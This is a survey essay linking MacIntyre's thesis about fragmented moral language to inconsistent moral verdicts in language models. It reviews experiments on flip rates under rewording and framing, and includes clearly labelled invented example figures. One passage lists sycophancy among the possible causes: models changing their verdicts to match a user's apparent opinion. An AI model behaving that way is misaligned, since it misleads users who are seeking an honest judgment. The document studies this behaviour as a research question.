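# Inconsistent moral judgments in language models and the fragmented moral language of their training text

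## MacIntyre's claim about modern moral language and how models learn from text

Large language models learn from huge collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. When asked whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, a model will usually give a verdict with reasons. Rewording the question sometimes changes the verdict, even when every morally relevant fact stays the same. Models' stated preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Anyone who hopes to base an AI system's values on such judgments needs to know why they shift.

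One possible explanation for the inconsistency comes from moral philosophy. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that modern moral language consists of pieces of older traditions, cut off from the beliefs and practices that gave them sense. This is the fragmentation thesis. If this thesis is right, a model trained on modern text might learn the disorder along with the vocabulary, and its inconsistent judgments would then reproduce conflicts between traditions in that text. This hypothesis is called inherited fragmentation. A serious alternative is generic non-robustness, the hypothesis that models change their answers on any subject when the wording changes, and that the inconsistency has nothing to do with morality.

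### Science after the catastrophe

*After Virtue* opens with a thought experiment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* retells. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists. A political movement takes power, abolishes science teaching, and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Later, some enlightened people try to revive science, but they have only charred pages, bits of theories, and instruments whose purpose nobody remembers. They reassemble these under the old names. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston while knowing little of either, and children memorize what survives of the periodic table.

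Many of the sentences these people use are correct, but they lack the body of theory and practice that working scientists once used to judge when a sentence applied and what would count against it. So their theories conflict, and they have no agreed way to choose between them.

MacIntyre's hypothesis is that moral language is in this state now. People still say "ought", "duty" and "justice", but they have largely lost the understanding that made those words usable. Nobody in the story notices the loss. Meléndez stresses in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement* that MacIntyre thought philosophers who only analysed current usage would never detect the disorder, because one has to know the history to see it. This should worry anyone who inspects a model's moral prose for signs of trouble, since people can still write fluent, well-formed sentences with the fragments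 that remain.

In *The Claims of After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1984) blamed the fragmentation of moral language on the failure of Enlightenment thinkers to find a rational, secular defence of shared moral principles. Laidlaw (2016), in *Can We Be Both Modern and Virtuous?*, explains why MacIntyre thinks they had to fail. Aristotle and the medieval Christian thinkers after him relied on three ideas: people as they are, people as they would be if they fulfilled their purpose, and the moral rules that lead from one condition to the other. The Enlightenment philosophers dropped the purpose, kept the rules, and tried to derive them from human nature as it is. This failed because the rules were meant to guide people towards the purpose that the philosophers had dropped.

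MacIntyre compares modern moral language to Polynesian taboo, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts. When European explorers arrived, the islanders could tell them that a practice was taboo but could not explain why, or exactly what "taboo" meant. The prohibitions had outlasted the practical reasons for them. MacIntyre thinks people now use the word "immoral" in much the same way.

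Critics dispute this story of decline. The anthropologist Laidlaw argues that hostility to everything modern and liberal distorts MacIntyre's account of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pluralists reply that moral debates never had a resolution, because there are many legitimate ideas of the best life.

### Three arguments about abortion

MacIntyre's evidence for the disorder is the way people argue. The book sets out rival arguments about war, abortion, and the claims of equality and liberty in social justice. The abortion debate is a good example of the disorder.

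One side argues that everybody has rights over their own body, so the mother may decide whether to have an abortion as long as the embryo is essentially part of her body. It concludes that abortion is permissible and that the law should allow it.

A different argument rests on consistency. No one can will that their mother had aborted them, except perhaps if the embryo had been dead or gravely damaged, so no one can consistently deny others the life they claim for themselves. A mother therefore has no general right to an abortion, although it does not follow that the law should forbid it.

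The remaining argument starts from the premise that moral law forbids murder, the taking of innocent life. An embryo is an identifiable individual that differs from a newborn only in being at an earlier stage of development, and its life is innocent if any life is. Abortion is therefore murder and should be illegal.

MacIntyre finds three features in debates of this kind, and *After Virtue* gives each of them a short analysis.

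The feature that matters most for language models is what MacIntyre calls conceptual incommensurability. The rival arguments start from premises that no shared standard can rank. Each conclusion follows from its premises, or would with a little tidying. A defender of bodily rights can find no slip in the logic of the murder argument and still reject its premise, or the weight it should carry against a different premise. Rights, universal consistency and the moral law are different kinds of consideration, and modern society has no settled procedure for weighing them. Once the parties have argued back to their premises, they are left with "pure assertion and counter-assertion".

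Yet everyone in the abortion debate presents their case as an impersonal argument, appealing to standards that are supposed to bind any rational person. A commanding officer's order, by contrast, draws its force from who gives it and who receives it. MacIntyre takes the appeal to impersonal standards as a sign that people still aspire to be rational about morality. This is one reason he rejects emotivism, the theory that moral judgments only express feelings or preferences, as an account of what moral words mean. But he thinks it comes uncomfortably close to describing how people now use those words.

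Finally, the concepts have mixed historical origins. In the abortion debate, the idea of rights descends from John Locke, the demand for universal consistency from Immanuel Kant, and the moral law from Thomas Aquinas. In the war debate, the idea of justice descends from Aristotle, deterrence from Machiavelli, and liberation from Fichte and Marx. MacIntyre says each concept once belonged to a larger body of theory and practice that gave it a function. He suspects in *After Virtue* that the resulting mixture, which admirers call pluralism, is "an unharmonious melange of ill-assorted fragments".

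So far this describes disagreements between people, each of whom may be entirely consistent, whereas a language model's inconsistency lies within a single speaker. Only one part of MacIntyre's thesis bears on whether a single speaker contradicts itself. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, a person who cannot win an argument against an opponent by giving reasons cannot win it against themselves either. Their own choice of premises is then arbitrary, and they will find it easy to revise when it becomes inconvenient.

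### What MacIntyre means by a tradition

MacIntyre uses "tradition" to mean nearly the opposite of what the word suggests, which is something old that people repeat without question. His definition affects what to look for in a model.

MacIntyre's account rests on the idea of a practice. A practice is a complex cooperative activity, such as chess, medicine or farming, with goods that a person can get only by doing it well. His example is a child who learns chess in order to win candy. As long as the child plays only for candy, the child has every reason to cheat. Once the child cares about the kind of skill that only chess offers, cheating defeats the purpose. People learn the standards of a practice by taking part and being corrected by those who are already good at it.

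MacIntyre defines a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", which is partly about the goods that the tradition exists to pursue. In a hospital that carries a tradition of medicine, people will keep disputing what good medicine is. *After Virtue* holds that traditions in good order embody "continuities of conflict", and that a tradition whose members have stopped arguing is dying or dead.

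Disagreement alone is therefore not a symptom of fragmented moral language. Meléndez points out that Athens also had radical moral disagreement in the fifth century BC, long before the Enlightenment could have caused it. On Meléndez's reading, MacIntyre is complaining about insoluble disagreement. The Athenians still defined the virtues in terms of the city and competition within it, and this seems to have left them some way of restoring agreement, although Meléndez finds MacIntyre far from clear on the point. A critic can fairly ask what happens when two whole traditions conflict. In his later books, MacIntyre tries to show how one tradition can defeat another by rational means.

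To show that a language model's training text contains fragmented moral language, a researcher has to find opposite moral opinions that rest on premises with no common standard for judging between them. Opposite opinions alone are not enough, because two Thomists can disagree about lying and still share the means of settling the matter.

### How a model learns from text

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web and from books. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Written out, it minimises the average of

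−log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it),

a penalty that is near zero when the model gave the true token a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Nothing in the formula rewards truth, wisdom or moral consistency, except where these help to predict the text.

A made-up example shows how this could produce unstable verdicts. Suppose passages that describe abortion in terms of a woman's control over her body go on to call it permissible nine times in ten, and passages that speak of an unborn child go on to condemn it nine times in ten. The best possible model of this text will give 90% to "permissible" after the first kind of opening and 90% to "wrong" after the second. Both predictions are accurate, because the model was trained to predict likely continuations, not to judge abortion. When such a model writes, it normally draws each token at random according to its predicted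 probabilities, so even an identical prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on examples of good answers, and then on comparisons. People, or other models standing in for them, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices developers train a preference model, a separate model that gives each answer a score. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

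1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either one, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The preference model learns only from the raters' choices, though one rater may have chosen an answer on Kantian grounds, another on Thomist grounds, and a third because it was more polite.

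### From a fragmented culture to a fragmented model

In its short form, the argument for inherited fragmentation is that the text is fragmented and the model learns the text's patterns, so the model's verdicts are fragmented. The argument needs further premises to be valid.

1. Modern moral language consists of pieces of older traditions, with no shared standard for ranking them. (Historical and philosophical. No experiment on a model could establish it.)
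2. The pre-training text contains this language in roughly the state in which modern people use it. (Empirical.)
3. In pre-training, a model learns the patterns of that text, including which moral considerations and conclusions go with which wordings. (Empirical.)
4. Neither pre-training nor post-training leads the model to rank the pieces or reconcile them. (Empirical.)
5. When a user asks for a verdict, the wording of the case largely determines which piece the model applies. (Empirical.)
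6. Therefore the model's verdicts on a single case will conflict, and they will conflict where the traditions do. (The conclusion, and itself open to test.)

Nobody appears to have published this argument about language models. Some writers on AI alignment draw on MacIntyre to make a related complaint, that training on preferences or written rules produces the appearance of values without the community that would give them content. So inherited fragmentation has no standard statement, and no established defender who has said what evidence would count against it.

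The opening premise is MacIntyre's own, and all the controversy already described applies to it. The philosopher of religion Jeffrey Stout accepts much of MacIntyre's history but holds that the fragments of older moral languages have grown together into something like a creole, a new moral language with working rules of its own. If he is right, a model trained on that language could be quite coherent.

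The training text may not be a fair sample of modern moral language. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that mainly English text can skew a model towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. That skew helps the argument, because MacIntyre was diagnosing the modern West. But large collections of books are likely to include the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Summa Theologiae* more or less complete, along with centuries of commentary, and this weakens the argument. The survivors in the thought experiment had torn pages, whereas a model may have seen whole libraries. MacIntyre could answer that reading about a practice such as chess, however widely, is different from submitting to its standards. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the diagnosis, because the model would then lack a tradition through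 taking part in none, however orderly its text.

The claim that models learn the moral patterns in their training text has the best direct support. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on several openly available models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to some concept. There was one probe for each of the six categories in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The six directions were distinct but partly overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. A comparison with a matched group of non-moral concepts showed that the shared part was specific to morality. This structure appeared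 early in pre-training, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that it reflects the statistics of the text.

The same study tested for the theory's own division between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups, and found no sign of it. This result is weak evidence against the division, because there are only ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual 5% threshold for significance.

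These results are consistent with inherited fragmentation but are only weak evidence for it. Moral concerns such as care and loyalty are not traditions, since a Thomist and a Kantian can both care about fairness and still disagree over what it demands and why. The probes also measured how models represent moral concepts, not how they reach verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson reports that models represent the tension between moral concerns rather than a settled judgment, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true. But a thoughtful and perfectly consistent judge would also represent that tension before ruling.

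The premise about reconciliation is the most open to challenge. Models answer consistently on some subjects where their training text contains plenty of conflict. The text includes people who insist that the Earth is flat, and a model can learn to continue their sentences in character while still telling a user that the Earth is round. Predicting what different people write seems to require keeping track of who is writing, and a model that does this need not waver between those people's views when it answers as an assistant. Post-training further encourages consistency by rewarding one recognisable manner of answering across very many prompts. A defender of inherited fragmentation can reply that people have an agreed method for settling the shape of the Earth but not for settling disputes about abortion, so training has nothing to converge on in the moral case. If so, models should be less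 consistent on moral questions than on factual ones, and least consistent where the premises are incommensurable.

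## Rival explanations and what each predicts

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes after an edit meant to leave the moral content unchanged. A high flip rate on moral questions alone is little evidence that the inconsistency comes from fragmented training text. Some moral conflicts may have no right answer, so even a model trained on perfectly orderly moral text might give inconsistent answers about abortion and consistent ones about the shape of the Earth. At least five explanations could account for a changed verdict, and a test helps to choose between them only where they predict different results.

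### Five explanations

If models inherit the fragmentation of their training text, their verdicts should depend on which moral tradition's vocabulary the prompt evokes. The language a prompt is written in might have a similar effect. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that moral ratings differed across nine languages, more for some scenarios than for others. But a model that reads some languages badly could produce the same pattern.

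A general lack of robustness, not specific to morality, could explain inconsistent moral judgments. A model may favour the first option, or "yes", whatever the subject. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that researchers cannot interpret an apparent difference in values if an equivalent format would reverse it. Irrelevant circumstances seem to sway people too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites an experiment linking the smell of cinnamon rolls to helpful behaviour.

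A changed verdict may also be a reasonable response to information in the new wording. If someone describing a family quarrel adds, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," a sensible judge might well blame them more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, therefore separate edits that preserve a dilemma from edits that add to it. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 of the edited dilemmas they checked kept the core conflict. Still, the two kinds of edit are hard to separate because retelling a story from another point of view can, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept, subtly change how responsible someone seems or how deliberate their actions look.

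Deciding what counts as relevant information can require a moral judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed anonymous hostages to "your family" and measured how far the verdict moved. They put each version to a model in three question forms and two option orders, ten times each, and averaged the sixty answers so that the effects of format would largely cancel out. The remaining shift is mostly a response to the family tie. A strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, would call that response a bias, while someone who thinks people owe their families special protection would call it correct. Researchers who classify the edit as irrelevant are therefore siding with the utilitarian.

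A fourth explanation is that morality itself contains the conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a genuine dilemma when they ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Even a perfect judge would then have no decisive reason for one verdict. Foundational pluralism can lead to this view. *Value Pluralism*, in the same encyclopedia, defines it as the view that there are several basic moral values, with no single value that covers them all. If such values conflict, as *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) argues, a clash between verdicts need not be a sign of error.

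Finally, post-training may cause the inconsistency. Raters may reward answers that agree with them, and a model that has learned to agree with users will change its verdict when the user's apparent opinion changes. Developers may also train a model on written principles that clash, such as respecting people's choices and protecting them from harm. Unless the principles are ranked, the wording of the question may determine which one the model applies.

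### Predictions on six tests

Six tests can help distinguish these explanations. The first runs an identical prompt many times to measure the noise floor, which is how often the model's verdicts differ when the prompt is unchanged. The second makes the same edits to non-moral questions of similar difficulty as to the moral ones. The third uses clustering to check whether the verdicts sort into several outlooks, meaning sets of moral priorities that each rank cases consistently. The other three confine the model to one moral tradition, compare models of different sizes, and retrain a model without one tradition's documents.

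The table gives what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause at work.

| Test | Inherited fragmentation | Generic non-robustness | Reasonable response | Conflict within morality | Post-training effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Some self-disagreement on contested cases; rewording adds much more | Self-disagreement on any close question; rewording adds more | Little self-disagreement; rewording matters only if it conveys something | Self-disagreement on balanced cases; rewording adds little | Little from flattery; some where principles clash |
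| Matched non-moral questions | Fewer flips than on moral questions | As many flips | As many flips, if the edits convey as much | Fewer flips | As many from flattery; otherwise flips wherever the principles apply |
| Clustering | Several outlooks, divided along the lines of traditions | No stable outlooks, though repeated errors can resemble them | One outlook, once the analysis includes what the wording conveys | Several outlooks, one for each way of ranking the values | Clusters that follow the user's opinion or the written principles |
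| Restriction to one tradition | Flips fall to about the non-moral rate | Little change | Little change | Flips fall if the tradition ranks the values, and otherwise remain | Little change in flattery; fewer flips if the tradition settles the clash of principles |
| Larger models | No steady fall in flips | Flips fall | Flips remain where the wording conveys something relevant | Flips remain on balanced cases | Depends on how developers train each model |
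| Removal of documents | Fewer flips towards that tradition's verdicts | No more effect than removing other text | Little effect, unless the documents taught the model what the wording implies | Flips may fall, because the model learns less about one side | Little effect |

The tests separate inherited fragmentation from generic non-robustness fairly well. If a model reverses its answers just as often on equally difficult non-moral questions, there is no reason to invoke MacIntyre. Removing documents from the training text is a more direct test, provided that a control model loses the same amount of unrelated text. Comparing models of different sizes is a much weaker test, because inherited fragmentation is compatible with either result. A larger model may learn the rival vocabularies better, which would increase the conflict between them, or it may get better at tracking who is writing,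 which would help it answer from a single viewpoint.

Some pairs of explanations need a small extra test to tell them apart. The order of the options carries no information about the case, so a verdict that changes with the order shows non-robustness and cannot be a reasonable response. To separate a reasonable response from inherited fragmentation, the researcher can state in both versions whatever only one version implied. If the verdict still flips, the implied information cannot be the cause. Running the tests on the same model before post-training shows whether post-training introduced the inconsistency.

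Flattery and reasonable response are harder to distinguish. When a user describing a quarrel writes "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", the sentence might be evidence about the quarrel or a hint about which answer the user wants. One test is to move the sentence into a story about strangers. If it changes the model's verdict only when the user is seeking approval, flattery is the better explanation.

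Three of the five explanations predict some kind of cluster in moral verdicts, so testing for clusters cannot settle much, even though it looks like the test best suited to MacIntyre's thesis. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that several consistent rankings often predicted models' choices better than one noisy ranking, but some models also showed several rankings of city populations, which don't involve values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found little support for a mixture of rankings in the moral choices it tested.

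### Fragmented text or conflicted morality?

Inherited fragmentation and conflict within morality make nearly the same predictions because, under both explanations, the model learns the conflict from its training text. If loyalty and honesty truly conflict, people will have defended both, and the text will contain both sides. The same would be true if the conflict came from the remains of older traditions. Deleting the documents on one side could make the model more consistent in either case. That result would show that the conflict is in the text, but not how it got there.

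MacIntyre and the pluralists disagree about whether moral debates ever had a shared standard, and models offer no direct evidence on that.

Restricting a model to one tradition comes closest to separating the two explanations. On MacIntyre's account, a tradition in good order has standards for settling disputes that fragments lack. If a model reasoned faithfully within one tradition and still gave opposite verdicts on the same case, that would be evidence for real conflict, or at least against the idea that mixing traditions is the whole problem. But the model may fail to follow the instruction. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) found that small models prompted to follow one school of ethics still contradicted themselves, in 78% of comparisons in the worst scenarios. If the model reversed its verdicts less often, that would be ambiguous too, because any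 firm ranking of moral considerations, even an arbitrary one, will produce steady verdicts.

Another approach is to use cases in which a single principle conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. The duty to save a child applies equally to both, and no second moral tradition is involved. If models' answers vary as much in such cases as they do on abortion, fragmentation is not needed to explain the inconsistency. The result would still be open to dispute, because those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist reply that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, so a model that names different children on different runs has made no mistake.

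Inconsistent answers also don't show that morality itself is in conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other from conflicts in which one does, but the person can't tell which one. A model that can't find the answer to a hard case behaves much like a model facing a case that has no answer.

### Why the useful question is about shares

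Nothing prevents several of these causes from operating at once, and some of them need each other. Let *b* stand for the balance of reasons as a model weighs them, positive if they favour "permissible", and let *w* stand for a nudge from the wording. A simple model of the verdict is

probability of "permissible" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*)).

Suppose one wording nudges the model by +0.5 and another by −0.5. In a perfectly balanced case, where *b* = 0, the probability moves from 62% to 38% and the usual verdict flips. In a clear case, where *b* = 4, the same nudges move it from 99% to 97%, and the usual verdict stays the same. A flip therefore requires both a balanced case and a model whose answers depend on wording. The non-moral questions must also be equally close calls, or the moral questions will produce more flips merely because they are harder.

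A flip therefore often has no single cause, but a researcher can measure how far the flip rate falls when one cause is removed. The shares of flips attributed to each cause need not add up to 100%. In the balanced case, removing either the balance or the nudge would prevent the flip, so the whole effect could be attributed to each. To account for this overlap, a researcher can measure the flip rate with neither cause, with each alone and with both, and report the joint effect separately.

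Statistical methods for dividing up variation help with part of this. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the spread of a model's answers over ten random seeds with the spread over thirty wordings. This separates the effect of chance from the effect of wording but does not explain why wording matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also allows for interactions, as when a wording affects some questions more than others. It assumes that all the wordings measure the same thing. This is a large assumption for moral cases, because a model can reasonably change its answer between wordings only if they convey different things.

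### One dilemma, with invented results

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. Suppose a researcher writes two versions of this dilemma with the same facts. The family version uses the language of a son's devotion, and the civic version uses the language of a citizen's duty to resist injustice. Both ask whether he should stay with his mother or leave to fight. All the results that follow are invented.

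Over 100 runs each, the model answers "stay" 90 times to the family version and "go" 80 times to the civic version. Two runs of the family version disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and two runs of the civic version disagree 32% of the time, so random variation alone produces an average of 25% disagreement. A family run and a civic run disagree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so rewording adds 49 percentage points of disagreement.

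The researcher then asks the model an equally close non-moral question, about which of two bridge designs will cost less over fifty years, in two styles of prose. Rewording adds 10 points on this question, so as a first estimate, generic non-robustness accounts for about 10 of the 49 points.

Sartre's case also leaves it unclear whether the student would ever reach the fighting, and the civic version may suggest that he would. When both versions state that he has an even chance, disagreement between them falls from 74% to 62%, so 12 points of the disagreement look like a reasonable response to what the wording implied about his chances. Post-training seems to contribute little to the disagreement, since neither version hints at the user's opinion and the same model disagrees almost as much before post-training.

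If the causes add up, which is doubtful, 27 points of disagreement remain. Across forty more dilemmas, the model's verdicts fall into two outlooks, one that puts personal ties first and one that puts impartial duties first. A model ten times larger does no better. Retraining without texts on civic duty lowers disagreement on the original versions to 48%, while removing the same amount of unrelated text leaves it at 73%. These results are consistent both with inherited fragmentation and with the view that the student really does have two duties and cannot fulfil both.

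The model gives conflicting verdicts across the original versions 45% of the time when it is told to answer strictly as a follower of Aquinas. That is well below 74% but still above the 35% expected from chance and generic non-robustness. The extra 10 points might arise because Aquinas's principles leave a conflict unresolved, or because the model stops answering as a follower of Aquinas when the wording changes. To tell which, the researcher would have to read the model's reasons as well as count its verdicts.

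## Measuring how often a model's moral verdicts change

Researchers have measured on real models what the Sartre example illustrated with invented figures. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the cases. Because close calls flip more easily, a flip rate describes a model and a set of cases together.
2. Give the model each case several times, unchanged, to find the noise floor.
3. Edit each case in a way meant to leave its moral content alone, for instance by changing the weather.
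4. Have people check that the edits did leave the moral content alone.
5. Give the model the edited cases and count the flips.
6. Compare the flip rate with the noise floor, because only the excess can come from the edits.

The flip rate is a simple fraction:

flip rate = cases in which the verdict changed / cases tested.

The most direct noise floor is the fraction of verdicts that change between two runs of an identical prompt. If a model gives verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ, two runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ *p*ₖ².

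Normalized entropy measures how widely a model's repeated verdicts on one case are spread:

NE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *K* is the number of possible verdicts. It is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives every verdict equally often. With five possible verdicts, fifteen runs that split 14 to 1 have a normalized entropy of 0.15, and a 12 to 3 split gives 0.31.

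### Quarrels from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied this procedure to 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or there is too little information.

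A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven edited versions of each post. Three were surface edits, which removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one ("The weather that day was unusually warm for the season"). Two changed the point of view, retelling the story either in the first person without Reddit slang or in the third person about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a claim that the narrator's friends agreed. The models gave about 129,000 verdicts on the edited posts and judged each original post three times.

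| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view edits | Flips after persuasive cues | Posts on which three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

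Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of the models' self-disagreement rates (4 to 13%). Point-of-view edits flipped 24.3%. In about 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under every surface edit but flipped when the point of view changed.

Flips were more common on posts where the model was already unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts fifteen times each, and average normalized entropy ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek. The predicted chance of a flip was 15–25% for posts with an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% for posts with an entropy of 0.4. But Sauter and Schirmer found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 often reversed their judgments when an edit added an emotional consideration or one about consequences, even though the models were rarely near 50/50 on the unedited scenarios.

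Using five possible verdicts also raises the number of flips. Of the flips after content edits, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest were smaller changes, such as from "nobody is at fault" to "the other party is at fault". If only changes in the narrator's blame counted as flips, the rate across all eleven edits would fall from 12.4% to about 7%.

In another experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the text of each post fixed and changed the instructions. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Agreement between these structured protocols was only 67.6% according to the paper's abstract, but the paper's results for individual models average about 73% for each pair of protocols.

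Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data do not quite support their conclusion that the protocol matters more than anything in the story. They tested protocols on a sample of 1,200 posts that gave four of the verdicts equal weight. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The protocol sample therefore contained a much larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily.

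### Subtracting the noise

Subtracting the noise rate from the flip rates leaves 16 points for the point-of-view edits (24.3 − 8.3) and −0.8 points for the surface edits (7.5 − 8.3). The negative result suggests that the two kinds of rate are not comparable. The noise rate counts a post if any of three identical runs disagreed. The flip rate compares one run on the edited post with the majority of three runs on the original, which leaves less room for chance disagreement.

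Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts and gives the less common one with probability *q*. The probability that three runs do not all agree is 3*q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.05 this is 14%, but a fresh run would differ from the majority of the earlier three only about 6% of the time. The second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first, so a comparable noise floor for the four models would be between 2.8% and 5.5%, not 8.3%.

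Subtracting that floor leaves about 2 to 5 points for surface edits and 19 to 22 for point-of-view edits. So surface edits probably have a small effect, contrary to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case, since its surface-edit rate of 7.3% is nearly double even the uncorrected floor of 3.9%.

The corrected figures are still rough because the effects of noise and editing don't simply add. If an edit reverses a model's usual verdict, chance will sometimes reverse it back, so subtracting the whole floor understates the edit's effect. Running both versions many times, as in the Sartre example, is better but takes more compute.

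### "Should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) kept the story the same and changed whether the question was worded positively or negatively. In one of its 14 dilemmas, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. He has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. In one version, the model must agree or disagree with "He should rob the store". In another, the statement is "He should not rob the store". Two more complicated versions also mention saving the daughter. Sixteen models answered each version 30 times.

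Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across the versions minus the lowest, so it runs from 0 to 1. Chance alone will produce some gap, which they estimated by simulation and subtracted. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most stable model after this correction, the index fell from 0.18 to 0.07. All sixteen models varied more than chance would explain.

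The four small open-weight models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, had the most dramatic result. They endorsed the action 24% of the time when the question used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". This difference mostly reflects a tendency to answer "disagree" rather than a moral reversal. Endorsing the action in the "should not" version meant disagreeing with the prohibition, so the models agreed with the prohibition only 23% of the time. They therefore agreed with about a quarter of the statements in both versions.

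The verdicts of larger commercial models changed less on average. Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% among the American models and fell from 37% to 21% among the Chinese ones. The change could be much larger in individual cases, such as the robbery, where the American models' endorsement rose from 40% to 98%.

The scoring inflates these figures. When people read a sample of the answers, 39 of the 102 that counted as endorsements did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those 39 the model's reasoning opposed it. The answer format required a decision before any reasoning, and in 13% of the sample the decision and the reasoning conflicted. With human coding, estimated endorsement across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a much smaller gap. Someone who thinks that robbing the store is permissible but not required could also coherently reject both statements, but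 the human coders found only one answer that took this view.

### Why ten paraphrases gave a better result

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict all this. Madur tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios, both with instant answers and with thinking mode on. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases. In both modes, every model gave the two paraphrases the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs.

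Ten pairs are too few to show much. A model with a true flip rate of 7.5%, the surface rate on the Reddit posts, would score nine or ten out of ten 83% of the time. A model that flipped on one pair in five would score that well 38% of the time. Good scores from five models are better evidence than a good score from one, but all five answered the same ten pairs.

The studies also used different cases and edits. Madur's scenarios draw heavily on textbook examples such as the trolley problem, and Madur accepts that the models may have memorized the usual answers. A paraphrase keeps the question and the answer options the same, whereas Elkins and Chun reversed what "agree" meant, and the point-of-view edits changed both the story and the labels on the verdicts. The results are compatible if models handle reworded sentences well but handle changes to the question, the genre or the form of the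 answer badly. The age of the models is a weaker explanation, because Elkins and Chun found large swings even in fairly recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

Thinking before answering does not always make a model's verdicts more consistent. In Madur's test it changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, and some of those changes may be chance, since verdicts varied between identical runs on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. With thinking, Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten consistent pairs to nine. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols 69% of the time with thinking and 68% without. On the negation test, however, the index was 0.20 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 0.47 for the ordinary version.

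### Choices that create or hide flips

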